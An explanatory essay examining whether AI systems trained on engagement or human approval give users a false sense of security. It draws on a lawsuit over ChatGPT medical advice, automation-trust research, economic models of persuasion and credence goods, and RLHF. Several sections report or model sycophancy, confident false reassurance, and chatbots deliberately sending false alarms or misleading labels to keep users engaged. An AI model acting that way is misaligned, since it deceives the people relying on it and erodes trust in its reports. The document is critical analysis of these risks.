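# Can AI systems optimised for engagement or trust create a false sense of security?

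## What is the concern, and what does it assume?

A person has a false sense of security when they judge a system, or their own situation, to be safer than it is and so take fewer precautions. Chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems can cause this just by wording wrong answers confidently. Some researchers worry about a more specific cause. Companies adjust the AI systems they sell partly according to how people react, including whether they like an answer, come back the next day or hand over more of their work. This may make a system sound dependable faster than it makes it dependable, and people who trust that impression will then check less than they should.

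In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI. According to Reuters, in *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), he claims that inaccurate advice from its chatbot ChatGPT, then running on a model called GPT-4o, kept him from seeking treatment for recurrent dizzy spells. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised him to limit his movement and stay at home, and that when he asked about tenderness in his groin, it told him this was likely nothing dangerous. The next day, according to the complaint, he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably brought on. He also alleges that ChatGPT's earlier answers included advice to consult a medical professional but that its later ones did not. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor or a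 substitute for medical care, and that it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions.

If every allegation is true, Winters received a wrong but soothing answer and stayed at home because of it. We still would not know why the answer was soothing. The model may have been bad at medicine, or its training may have favoured telling people that they are fine. OpenAI found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot overly agreeable, and withdrew the update, but that alone does not explain what happened in Winters's conversations.

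### The terms

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct, or its work sound, on a given kind of task. A chatbot that is reliable on spelling may be unreliable on blood clots. Reassurance is anything in an output that signals "you can rely on this" or "you are fine", such as confident wording, agreement, praise, warmth, or a report that the job succeeded. Reassurance is not a fault in itself, and it is good to hear "likely nothing dangerous" when that is true.

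*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is what the person then does. Trust is calibrated when it matches actual reliability, task by task. Trust can also lack what Lee and See call specificity. For example, a user who trusts a chatbot equally on recipes and drug doses may have about the right level of trust on average but a badly wrong level for doses.

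Overreliance means acting on an output that one should have checked or rejected. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. A programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole they have the expertise to spot has overrelied. A programmer who skips the same review but happens to get sound code has arguably overrelied too.

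A provider is the company that trains a system or sells access to it. Engagement is measured use, such as session length, messages sent, return visits or retention. An approval signal is a measure of whether people liked an output, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Engagement and approval can differ, because people may praise a conversation and never come back, or return daily to something they would rate poorly.

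Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In practice, a second model, the reward model, often scores outputs in people's place by predicting their ratings. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. A confident wrong answer to a neutral question is another kind of misplaced reassurance, even though it doesn't flatter the user.

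### The argument in six claims

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Providers gain when people approve of their systems and rely on them.
2. Optimising a system for approval or reliance raises reassurance faster than it raises reliability.
3. Users reward the result: they rate it higher, choose it more often or use it more.
4. Users read reassurance as a sign of reliability, and so check less.
5. Harm follows, because some of the errors they stop catching are costly.
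6. Experience and competition do not correct the problem.

All six claims are empirical, and any one could be false even if the other five are true. What remains of the concern would depend on which claim is false.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) note in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length survey led by researchers at Google DeepMind, that developers have an incentive to fit their products to users' preferences, because this wins adoption and loyalty. This can serve users well, but it becomes a problem when what pleases them is not what serves them. Claim 1, about providers' gains, could fail in those cases if lawsuits or lost customers made every bad answer expensive. Providers would then still gain from approval in general, but lose from approval they had not earned. The other claims might still hold, but providers would have a strong motive to find and fix the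 problem.

Claim 2 is about how fast trust grows relative to reliability, so it can be true even if reliability doesn't fall. People like correct answers as well as comforting ones, so training on approval can increase both. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct, and in which reward models favoured certainty over accuracy. These findings are a reason to expect trust to grow faster than reliability, but they leave open how large the gap is and whether it persists in a finished product.

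If users preferred candid assistants, claim 3 would fail, and training on approval might then discourage empty comfort. But the link between claims 2 and 3 is weaker than it appears, because the people whose ratings train a model may be paid raters who spend a minute on each answer. Training on their preferences can produce a system that its eventual users do not much like.

Claim 4 is about psychology, and Lee and See give some grounds for caution about it. Trust affects how much people rely on automation, but so do workload, lack of time and self-confidence. Lee and See also report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent caught 18.7%. So people who are disposed to trust automation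 do not necessarily monitor it poorly. This is only limited evidence against claim 4, because the claim concerns the trust that a particular answer evokes, not how trusting a person is in general.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence of overreliance on language models is generally lacking and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance, which is a fair explanation but doesn't show that harm is common. They also had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that the number of entries involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025. Wider use of AI would produce the same rise even if the systems had become no more reassuring. The overreliance entries also covered every kind of AI system, including many that were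 not trained for approval.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects misplaced trust. Gabriel and colleagues summarise a review of studies in which people's trust in robots started low and grew with contact, while trust in virtual agents and embedded software started high and fell, possibly because use exposed the gap between expectation and performance. However, the same chapter reports that personable behaviour, such as tailored reactions that create a sense of closeness, could win people's emotional trust even when reliability was low. Experience may therefore be less effective at correcting trust in personable systems. Most of these studies also took place in controlled settings, whereas a user at home may never learn that a system's advice was wrong. If claim 6 fails, misplaced trust would harm new users only until experience corrected it.

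Claims 2 and 4 matter most to the argument. People may still over-rely on AI systems if claim 2 is false, but optimisation would not be the cause. If claim 4 is false, the gap exists but does not change anyone's behaviour.

### What misplaced trust costs

Suppose an error costs $100, and a $10 check finds every error. A user who thinks the system is 95% reliable expects to lose $5 by not checking, which is less than the cost of the check, so the user does not check. If the system is in fact 80% reliable, the expected loss is $20, and misplaced trust leaves the user $10 worse off per decision, on average, than checking would have.

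In general, a check is worth making when reliability is below 90%, because (1 − reliability) × 100 is then more than 10. The table gives the results above and below that threshold.

| User believes | System is | User's choice | Expected cost | Cost with calibrated trust | Loss from miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | no check | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 80% | no check | 20 | 10 | 10 |
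| 80% | 80% | check | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | check | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Too little trust also does harm, as the last row shows, and not every overestimate does. A user who believes the figure is 89% when it is 80% but still checks loses nothing. Reassurance does harm when it leads someone to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

A more reliable system can leave its users worse off if it also makes them confident enough to stop checking its answers. Suppose a provider raises reliability from 80% to 88%, while warmer and more confident answers raise the user's estimate of it from 85% to 95%. If checking an answer costs 10 and an undetected error costs 100, the user checks every answer before the change and none afterwards. The user's average loss per answer rises from 10 to 12. The provider could truthfully advertise fewer errors, and the user would probably be happier with the product.

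This simplified example assumes that people weigh expected costs and that a check catches every error. If a check caught only half the errors, the expected cost to the user of a system at 80% reliability would be 20 with or without checking. Someone who uses an assistant for a task they do not understand is in roughly this position. Gabriel and colleagues single out such cases, including managing one's finances, because the user lacks the knowledge to challenge the advice. The sensible precaution there is to ask somebody else or not to use the system for that task. Checks may also become less effective over time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve and their outputs grow more convincing, the remaining errors become harder to detect.

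### Where the idea comes from

Most of this reasoning is older than chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can promote misuse. So the idea that overreliance may start with the people who build and install a system, before any operator makes a mistake, was already present in 1997, although abuse in this sense is closer to carelessness than to optimisation.

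Lee and See explain that trust takes the place of supervision when people cannot practically observe a machine directly. Their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. On Lee and See's account, people base their trust on what the automation does, how it works and why its designers made it. Chatbot users see little of how the system works and can judge what it does only on questions they could have answered themselves, so they are left with surface cues and a guess at the designers' purpose. Wording is one such cue. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users preferred software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" and submissive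 users preferred tentative phrasing, though neither preference depended on whether the advice was right.

This literature mostly did not consider machines that somebody keeps adjusting according to users' reactions. Paul Christiano did so in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how advanced AI might go wrong. In his first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasive strategies and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder to do this way, because trial and error needs a result that can be measured soon, and whether Bob was helped cannot be. Christiano also contrasts reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty, which is easier to measure, with increasing their knowledge about the world. He argues that machine learning widens the gap between such goals because it can search an enormous number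 of strategies for whatever improves the measured result.

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first, it does this mostly by preventing crime. Under enough pressure to improve these measures, it also hides failures and suppresses complaints, which gives citizens a false sense of security. For a while, people notice such problems and fix the measures. In Christiano's account, the fixes eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning and themselves rely on trial and error to improve something easily measured. This is the most pessimistic form of claim 6.

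The essay is a forecast about a whole society run with far more capable systems, and it contains no data. Christiano says that none of its concerns are novel. A fairly obvious reply is that the same technology can help people to reason and to check claims. Correctness is also easy to measure in some fields, such as programming, where code can be tested. Christiano's contrast is therefore strongest where people find out late or never whether an answer was right, as with much medical, financial and personal advice, and weaker where errors show up quickly.

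### Error, fraud and deserved dependence

Many stories about misplaced trust in AI involve plain error. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations, generated by a language model, to cases that did not exist. The lawyers relied too heavily on the model, and the episode gives some support to claims 4 and 5. It is no evidence for claim 2, because a model that nobody had tuned for approval might have invented the same cases in the same fluent prose. To separate plain error from the effects of tuning for approval, one would want to compare the same model with and without training on an approval signal, measuring reliability and reassurance in both versions. Incident reports and lawsuits seldom offer such a comparison.

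Fraud requires someone to know the truth and set out to mislead. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies that misled customers about the risks of smoking. The concern about approval does not require anyone to do this, because an engineer can pick the version of a model that raters prefer without noticing that it is also more soothing. The distinction is less clear if the provider later discovers the gap and keeps the version because it sells. It is even less clear in a case that Gabriel and colleagues imagine, where a user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit their tastes, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for this. Users generally cannot see what a system optimises for, so they may be unable to tell unintended drift from deceit.

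Finally, heavy dependence can be reasonable. Few people worry about losing their speed at mental arithmetic to calculators, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this is because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes of an error are usually low. They do worry about the loss of broader abilities such as critical reasoning, but they treat that as a separate harm, which can arise even where no single act of reliance was a mistake. In the worked example, the user who never checks a system that is 95% reliable is making the right choice. Figures for daily use or retention therefore cannot show overreliance by themselves. We also need to know how often the system was right on the tasks people gave it, and how serious a mistake would have been for them.

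## Do providers gain when reassurance exceeds reliability?

Providers track daily use and retention, and revenue often follows these figures whether or not the system's answers were good enough to justify the use. Claim 1, that providers gain when people approve of their systems and rely on them, therefore seems obvious. But a company also gains when customers trust a product that works, and it usually loses when they find out that a product doesn't. Providers therefore gain from unearned reassurance only while buyers can't tell that it is unearned.

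### Advice that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge after trying it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which are goods and services whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

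In the usual example, a garage replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, and the owner cannot tell the difference because the car runs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, call this overtreatment. Undertreatment is a cheap fix where the customer needed an expensive one, and overcharging is billing for work that the expert did not do. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may differ from other people in health or in their attitude to surgery, but the gap is consistent with experts recommending more to customers who cannot judge for themselves.

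Chatbots now answer questions in several fields that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) class as expert services of this kind, including medicine, law and finance. False reassurance is a form of undertreatment, because the user needed a doctor and got only reassurance. It can be harder to notice than a bad car repair. A driver knows the repair failed if the car still won't start, but someone who skips an examination on a chatbot's advice may notice nothing wrong for years. If nine lumps in ten are harmless, a chatbot that tells everyone with a lump not to worry will look right to nine users in ten.

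Whether AI advice is a credence good depends on the task, as its reliability does. It is not a credence good when errors show up quickly, as they often do in programming.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that markets can keep experts honest without any outside help. In their model, experts choose prices at which cheating does not pay, provided that three conditions hold:

- customers are alike;
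- it is so much cheaper to have one expert do both the diagnosis and the treatment that the customer in effect stays with whoever made the diagnosis;
- either the customer can verify which treatment they got, or the expert is liable for treatment that was too little.

AI advice fits these conditions badly. Users differ widely in what they know and need, and anyone can put the same question to a second chatbot within a minute. The third condition is partly met, since users can read the answer but can't tell from it how much checking went into it. When a condition is broken, we can't count on prices alone to keep the advice honest, although fraud is not certain and the kind of waste depends on which condition is broken.

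A mechanic earns more from replacing an engine than from adjusting it, but a chatbot provider that charges a flat fee earns the same whether the chatbot says "see a doctor" or "you are fine". Any incentive for the provider to favour one answer must therefore come from how that answer affects later use.

### Effort goes where somebody measures it

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of multitasking suggests how a provider could neglect reliability without deciding to. In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Stronger rewards for the tasks that are easier to measure draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to spend time on whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be better than performance pay when an important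 part of the job is hard to measure.

A provider that judges its engineers by thumbs-up ratings might put tone ahead of accuracy even if nobody there thinks tone matters more. As an invented example, suppose a week of work on accuracy removes 4 errors per 100 answers, while a week of work on tone adds 3 thumbs-up per 100 answers. If users notice every error and withhold a thumbs-up each time, the week on accuracy gains 4 thumbs-up per 100 answers. If they notice only one error in four, it gains 1. Work on tone therefore improves ratings more whenever users notice fewer than 75% of errors.

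The analogy is imperfect. Holmström and Milgrom's worker has limited attention, whereas a single change to a model can improve both accuracy and tone. Providers also test accuracy directly, using questions with known answers, and they compete on the scores. The theory therefore predicts neglect of accuracy mainly where such tests are hard to build.

### Persuading a user who reasons correctly

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 paper "Bayesian Persuasion" models how far one party can influence another who reasons without error. A sender chooses in advance a rule for which message to send in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, uses the message to work out how likely each situation is, and then acts in their own interest. The sender cannot mislead this receiver on average but can still choose how much to reveal.

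In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives advice that is correct 60% of the time. The provider can tell which answers are correct, but it can label any answer "rely on this". Acting on a wrong answer costs the user $100, and getting a correct one elsewhere costs $20, so the user relies on an answer only when at least 80% sure it is correct. The provider earns money each time the user relies on an answer.

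Without labels, the user is only 60% sure and always goes elsewhere. If the provider labels the reliable answers and no others, the user relies on 60% of answers. The provider can do better by labelling some of the unreliable answers too. If q is the share of unreliable answers that carry the label, the probability that a labelled answer is reliable is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q).

This stays at or above 0.8 as long as q is at most 0.375. At that limit, the label appears on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 75% of answers, and the user relies on all of them. A user who knows this policy has no false sense of security, because they correctly believe that labelled answers are reliable 80% of the time.

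Now suppose the user wrongly believes that only 10% of unreliable answers carry the label. When they see it, they put the chance that the answer is reliable at 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94%. The provider can then label everything, and the user will rely on every answer although only 60% are reliable. Any belief up to 37.5% has the same effect, so even a fairly suspicious user can come to rely on every answer.

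| Provider's policy | Labelled answers | Reliable among them | User's average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0% | – | $20 |
| Label only reliable answers | 60% | 100% | $8 |
| Also label 37.5% of unreliable ones; user knows | 75% | 80% | $20 |
| Label everything; user believes 10% | 100% | 60% | $40 |

A user with correct beliefs about the third policy pays the same as they would have paid without the system. Honest labels would have saved them $12 per answer, but the provider has turned that saving into extra reliance. Knowing the policy therefore protects the user from a false sense of security and from being worse off than before, but not from losing all the benefit the system could have given them. The fourth policy does harm the user, and it works only because the user misjudges how freely the provider gives the label.

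In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender also has to stick to the rule it announces. A real provider might promise to label answers sparingly and then label them all, and a user who expected this would ignore the label. A provider with wary users would therefore gain from proving that it keeps its promise, for example by letting outsiders publish how often labelled answers are right. Providers have much less reason to do so when users already trust the label.

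The user in the fourth row could become suspicious by counting labels. The policy they imagine would label 64% of answers, but every answer has the label, and they could notice this without learning whether any answer was right. A mistaken belief about the system's overall reliability is more likely to persist. Someone who thinks 94% of all answers are reliable expects few warnings, so seeing none would not surprise them.

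Better-informed users can protect the others up to a point. Suppose some users know the provider's policy, whatever it is, and the rest believe the 10% figure. If the provider labels everything, only the mistaken users rely on its answers, but they rely on all of them. If it labels 37.5% of unreliable answers, everybody relies on 75% of answers. Labelling everything therefore increases total reliance only when more than three-quarters of users are mistaken. However, an assistant that adapts to each user could remove this protection, because it would let the provider give careful labels to people who would notice the difference and generous ones to everybody else.

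### An engagement model that predicts false alarms

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) applies the same theory to emotional-support chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai. It is research in progress and contains a model but no data. The user is in a bad emotional state with probability p and otherwise in a good one. The chatbot can identify the state and sends one of two messages, "bad state" or "good state". The user keeps talking only if they think the probability of a bad state is at least x. The chatbot's payoff is 1 whenever the user keeps talking. The user gains 1 − x from talking when they need support, x from stopping when they don't, and nothing otherwise.

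If p is below x, the user would not talk without some prompting. The chatbot's best policy is to report every bad state truthfully and also to send "bad state" to a share of the users who are fine. That share is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x.

With p = 0.3 and x = 0.6, about 29% of the users who are fine get a false alarm, and half of all users keep talking. When users are more sceptical, at x = 0.8, 11% of those who are fine get a false alarm. Sceptics get more accurate warnings because they would stop talking to the chatbot if it raised the alarm too often.

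Pahuja and colleagues stress that these lies do not lower the user's expected payoff, which is (1 − p)x with or without them, or 0.42 in the example. This is right if the alternative is a silent chatbot. But they also treat a truthful chatbot as if it were silent, and assume that nobody would engage with it. On the model's own assumptions, users in a bad state would engage with a truthful chatbot, which would raise the average payoff to 0.54. The lies therefore leave the user 0.12 worse off than honesty would. As in the labelling example, the provider takes the whole benefit of what it knows.

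An extension of the model gives users some insight into their own state, in the form of a private feeling that is right with probability α. The chatbot now has to convince even users who feel fine, so the share of false alarms shrinks by a factor of (1 − α)/α. Pahuja and colleagues print the resulting engagement rate as (p/x) × (1 − α)/α, but this does not follow from their own formula. Everyone in a bad state still gets the "bad state" message and keeps talking, so direct substitution gives

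p × [1 + (1 − x)(1 − α)/(xα)].

If α is two-thirds, the rate in the example is 40%. The printed expression gives 25%, which must be too low, since the 30% of users in a bad state would certainly engage. This mistake matters because the printed rate falls to zero as self-knowledge becomes perfect, while the corrected rate falls only to p, so a chatbot that cannot lie still keeps the users who need it. The user's payoff also rises to 0.48 in this example, whereas the paper says it stays the same. Self-knowledge is therefore a better defence than the paper claims, provided the chatbot tries to keep its most doubtful users. If it did not need to keep them, it could mislead the rest more often.

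The lie in this model is a false alarm, the opposite of a false sense of security. The model assumes that worried people keep talking, so people who are fine hear that they are not. Where people use a system more when they feel safe, as in the labelling example, the same mathematics produces false comfort. To predict which way a provider that profits from engagement will be tempted to mislead, we therefore need to know whether worry or a feeling of safety brings people back.

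### Can a choice between two systems reward honesty?

Raters and buyers can often compare two systems, which might reward honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert, who knows the right answer, and a quack, who knows nothing. Each wants only to be chosen. The paper's main application is AI training in which a human rater picks the better of two answers. The quack represents a system that lacks the data or tools for the question but can still produce a plausible answer.

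In the basic model, the right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge's estimate of it may be off by up to some margin, so she can rule out any answer further than that from her estimate. Answers near the middle of the range are more likely to pass this test, so one might expect the quack to pander by always giving a middling answer, and perhaps the expert to distort the truth slightly as well.

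Hörner and Onuchic prove that this need not happen. In the equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack guesses at random across the whole range. If only one answer fits the judge's rough idea, she picks it. If both fit, she leans towards the more extreme one, which was less likely to seem plausible in advance, so the quack gains nothing by playing safe. By their formula, she still picks the quack about 21% of the time when her margin is 0.5, and about 5% of the time when it is 0.1.

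This is a serious objection to the idea that training on approval must produce flattery. But it depends heavily on a judge who wants only to find the better-informed system and takes no pleasure in hearing that she is right. It also depends on her favouring the surprising answer when she thinks both answers are equally likely to be the expert's. If she splits these ties evenly, the quack goes back to pandering, and she has no immediate reason not to split them evenly. A rater in a hurry has little reason to favour the surprising answer, and a rater who enjoys comfort will favour the other one. The game also has equilibria in which the messages carry no information, and the theorem does not show that real raters will reach the good equilibrium instead.

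Other changes to the model bring back some pandering by the quack, even while the expert stays truthful. This happens, for example, when right answers cluster in the middle, or when the judge trusts one speaker more from the start. If that trust is strong enough, she picks the favoured speaker whenever his answer is plausible, so when he is ignorant he does best to give a safe answer. In this model, a company's good reputation makes bland guesses more profitable, though we might expect it to discipline the company.

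### Why people might go on relying

In these models, each user or judge makes an isolated decision. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) instead follows people over repeated use. Users move between strategies, from challenging every output to accepting outputs by default, depending on how competent the system seems, which errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. People who mainly want to get a lot done take fluency and confidence as signs of quality, discover errors late and settle into accepting by default. People who start out cautious keep checking at least the outputs that matter most.

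Hila then describes what happens when everybody does this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two colleagues each get 3 if both check their AI-assisted work and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, the careful one gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both checked. Hila calls the resulting state delegation lock-in. Careful users join in because working slowly puts them at a disadvantage, and they may continue even after everyone's results have begun to get worse.

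These payoffs are assumptions. If clients pay extra for checked work, the careful colleague might get 5 instead of 1, and the dilemma disappears. Hila also allows for outcomes like this, in which a minority of users stay careful or institutions require people to show their sources. The model shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

A standard result, due to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, holds that sellers will disclose quality they can prove, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Hila argues that this fails for chatbots when designers can increase use through cues of trustworthiness and sycophancy instead of through output that is easy to verify. This is close to claim 1, but Hila argues for it in words without deriving it. The formulas describe users, and none includes a company choosing between honest disclosure and empty cues.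 Grossman and Milgrom's result also requires buyers to notice silence and draw conclusions from it, which the mistaken user in the labelling example fails to do.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a mathematical account of how trust can survive when it shouldn't. In this model from Google DeepMind, three points represent the user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would suit the user's changing circumstances. The probability that the user turns to the assistant is

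exp(−γd²),

where d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is how sensitive the user is to a mismatch. The distance from circumstances does not appear in this formula. User and assistant can therefore drift away from reality together while use stays high, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

Under the paper's default settings, the assistant's influence doubles the user's lag behind steadily changing circumstances, from 0.04 to 0.08. The gap between user and assistant is only 0.02, so the probability of use stays above 99%. Tomašev and colleagues also add a parameter for sycophancy, which hides part of the mismatch from the user. At a distance of 0.5, a user who sees the mismatch clearly would turn to the assistant 29% of the time, compared with 78% if sycophancy hides 80% of it.

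Much of this result depends on the assumption that the assistant has no knowledge of the circumstances and works only from a memory of what the user used to value, so it can only hold the user back. A chatbot giving medical advice may know much that the user does not, and could move them towards the truth. The probability of use also does not depend on how capable the assistant is. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as reasonable in a future where everyone has a highly capable assistant. The model is about values, so it is weak evidence on factual advice. But it does show a problem for any provider that judges its product by how much people use it, because usage figures look excellent in a trust trap.

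### What each way of charging rewards

Providers' incentives also depend on how they make money. The table lists four ways of charging and the incentives we would expect from each.

| Way of charging | What brings in more money | How unearned reassurance could pay | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals and upgrades | People renew because they feel well served | Extra use costs computing power and adds no revenue |
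| Fee per use | More work sent to the system | People delegate more and check less | Buyers watch the bill and may test the results |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Attention, and purchases that follow an answer | People trust a recommendation that somebody paid for | People may discount every answer once they notice |
| Companion app | Attachment and return visits | Comfort or worry, whichever keeps people talking | People may leave if they feel manipulated |

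A flat subscription removes a provider's motive to prolong conversations, and the provider may even prefer subscribers who use the system little. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out a similar effect in taxi fares, where the fixed part gives drivers a reason to serve many passengers and not to take the long way round. A subscription provider still has a motive to please users, though, because people who feel well served renew.

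Charging per use rewards volume, which raises the risk of overtreatment. Providers earn more from long answers, unnecessary steps and failed attempts that the user has to repeat. Reassurance adds to the volume if it leads people to hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves. But many of the customers who pay per use are software companies and other businesses, which are better able than most people to check whether the work was good.

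When a provider sells advertising, its users' trust is part of what it sells. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, worries about kickbacks like those in Gabriel and colleagues' example of the holiday-booking assistant. An advertiser gains most from users who don't suspect a kickback. But this misplaced trust is in a recommendation and need not spread to other answers. A provider paid by hotels has no direct reason to tell users that a lump is harmless, though it has a reason to keep them in the conversation.

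Companion apps seem the most exposed, because they sell company and users seldom ask whether an answer was correct. They lack many of the natural checks on a coding assistant. But judging by Pahuja and colleagues' model, such an app might profit from making people feel worse. The categories also overlap, since a companion app can charge a subscription and a general chatbot can carry advertising.

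We can use a provider's business model to decide where to look for a problem, but whether there is one depends on what its engineers measured and rewarded in training. A provider funded by subscriptions can still tune its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, and one funded by advertising can keep advertisers' money from influencing the answers.

### Would the market correct it?

None of these temptations would last long if customers learned quickly. A user might believe that 94% of answers are reliable when the true figure is 60%. If the user noticed every error, they would find about four in every ten answers and soon drop the belief. But if they noticed only one error in ten, they would see about 4 errors in 100 answers and conclude that the system is 96% reliable, which is slightly further from the truth than their original belief.

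Reputation has the same weakness because it reflects only what customers notice. If a million users each overlook nine errors in ten, their reviews will still be glowing. Schneier credits Uber's rules and technology, including its star ratings, with helping drivers and passengers who have never met trust each other. Ratings can work for safety because passengers know whether a driver threatened them. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer use taxi rides as an example of a credence good, because a stranger to the city can't tell whether the driver took the shortest route. A visitor who enjoyed the ride may give five stars to a driver who overcharged. The excessive agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update in 2025 was easier to correct than errors users overlook, because people could see it in the conversation itself.

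Competition between sellers can also fail to protect buyers who overestimate a product. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an insect repellent containing only 1% of the active ingredient DEET. Rival sellers drive the price down until none of them profits from the buyers' mistake, but buyers still pay for something worth less to them than it costs. This complicates claim 1, because AI companies as a group might earn nothing extra from unearned trust, even though each might lose customers by being the first to lower people's expectations. Claim 1 requires that a provider does better by reassuring users than by being candid when its rivals are not, which can be true even if every provider's profits are thin.

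On the other hand, competition makes second opinions easy to get. In the labelling example, the user is 80% sure of an answer that carries the provider's label. If a rival system applies the same policy but makes its mistakes independently, and it also endorses the answer, the user can be 91% sure. If both systems endorse the same wrong answers, the second opinion adds nothing. Systems trained on similar data and similar ratings may well share errors, so agreement between two chatbots may be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

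Business customers are probably the strongest check on unwarranted reassurance. A hospital or an insurer can test a system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes and get a good idea of its accuracy before buying. It can also write accuracy into the contract and switch suppliers if the results are poor. An individual can do very little of this. But the people who rely on a system are often not the ones who buy it. A retailer might want a customer-service chatbot that calms people down whether or not their complaints are justified, and an employer may renew a tool because staff like it. Other users will benefit from improvements made for demanding customers only if the provider sells them the same model with the same tuning.

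Schneier is more pessimistic. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we place in friends because of who they are, from social trust, which rests on reliability and predictability and lets us deal with strangers. He argues that people already confuse the two when they think of companies as friends, and that AI that converses in natural language and knows its users intimately will make the confusion worse. He calls such systems double agents because they will appear to work for the user while also serving their owners. Erickson's *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) takes its title from a similar worry. Schneier concludes that governments have to require trustworthy AI because the market will not produce it on its own.

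Schneier's argument is about corporations in general, and he offers no evidence comparing markets where customers can measure quality with markets where they cannot. The economic models support a narrower conclusion, that providers gain from unearned reassurance when errors stay hidden and users misjudge how freely the system reassures them. Providers gain much less when either condition fails. This favours one of Schneier's proposals, to make companies disclose how their systems work and what their biases are. In the labelling example, publishing how often "rely on this" was right would be enough to stop the user from relying on everything, even if they still could not judge any individual answer.

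## How does training on human approval produce unwarranted reassurance?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people like, but the ratings don't record why people liked them. Claim 2, that optimising for approval raises reassurance faster than reliability, therefore depends on how much people approve of answers for being correct and how much for sounding confident or agreeing with them.

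### From ratings to a finished model

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions. It has three steps:

1. **Ratings.** People see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. **Reward model.** This model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time.
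3. **Optimisation.** The first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training might settle on strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The algorithm therefore maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty and the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any given prompt, the best possible solution is

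new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's score. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives the direction in which it pushes.

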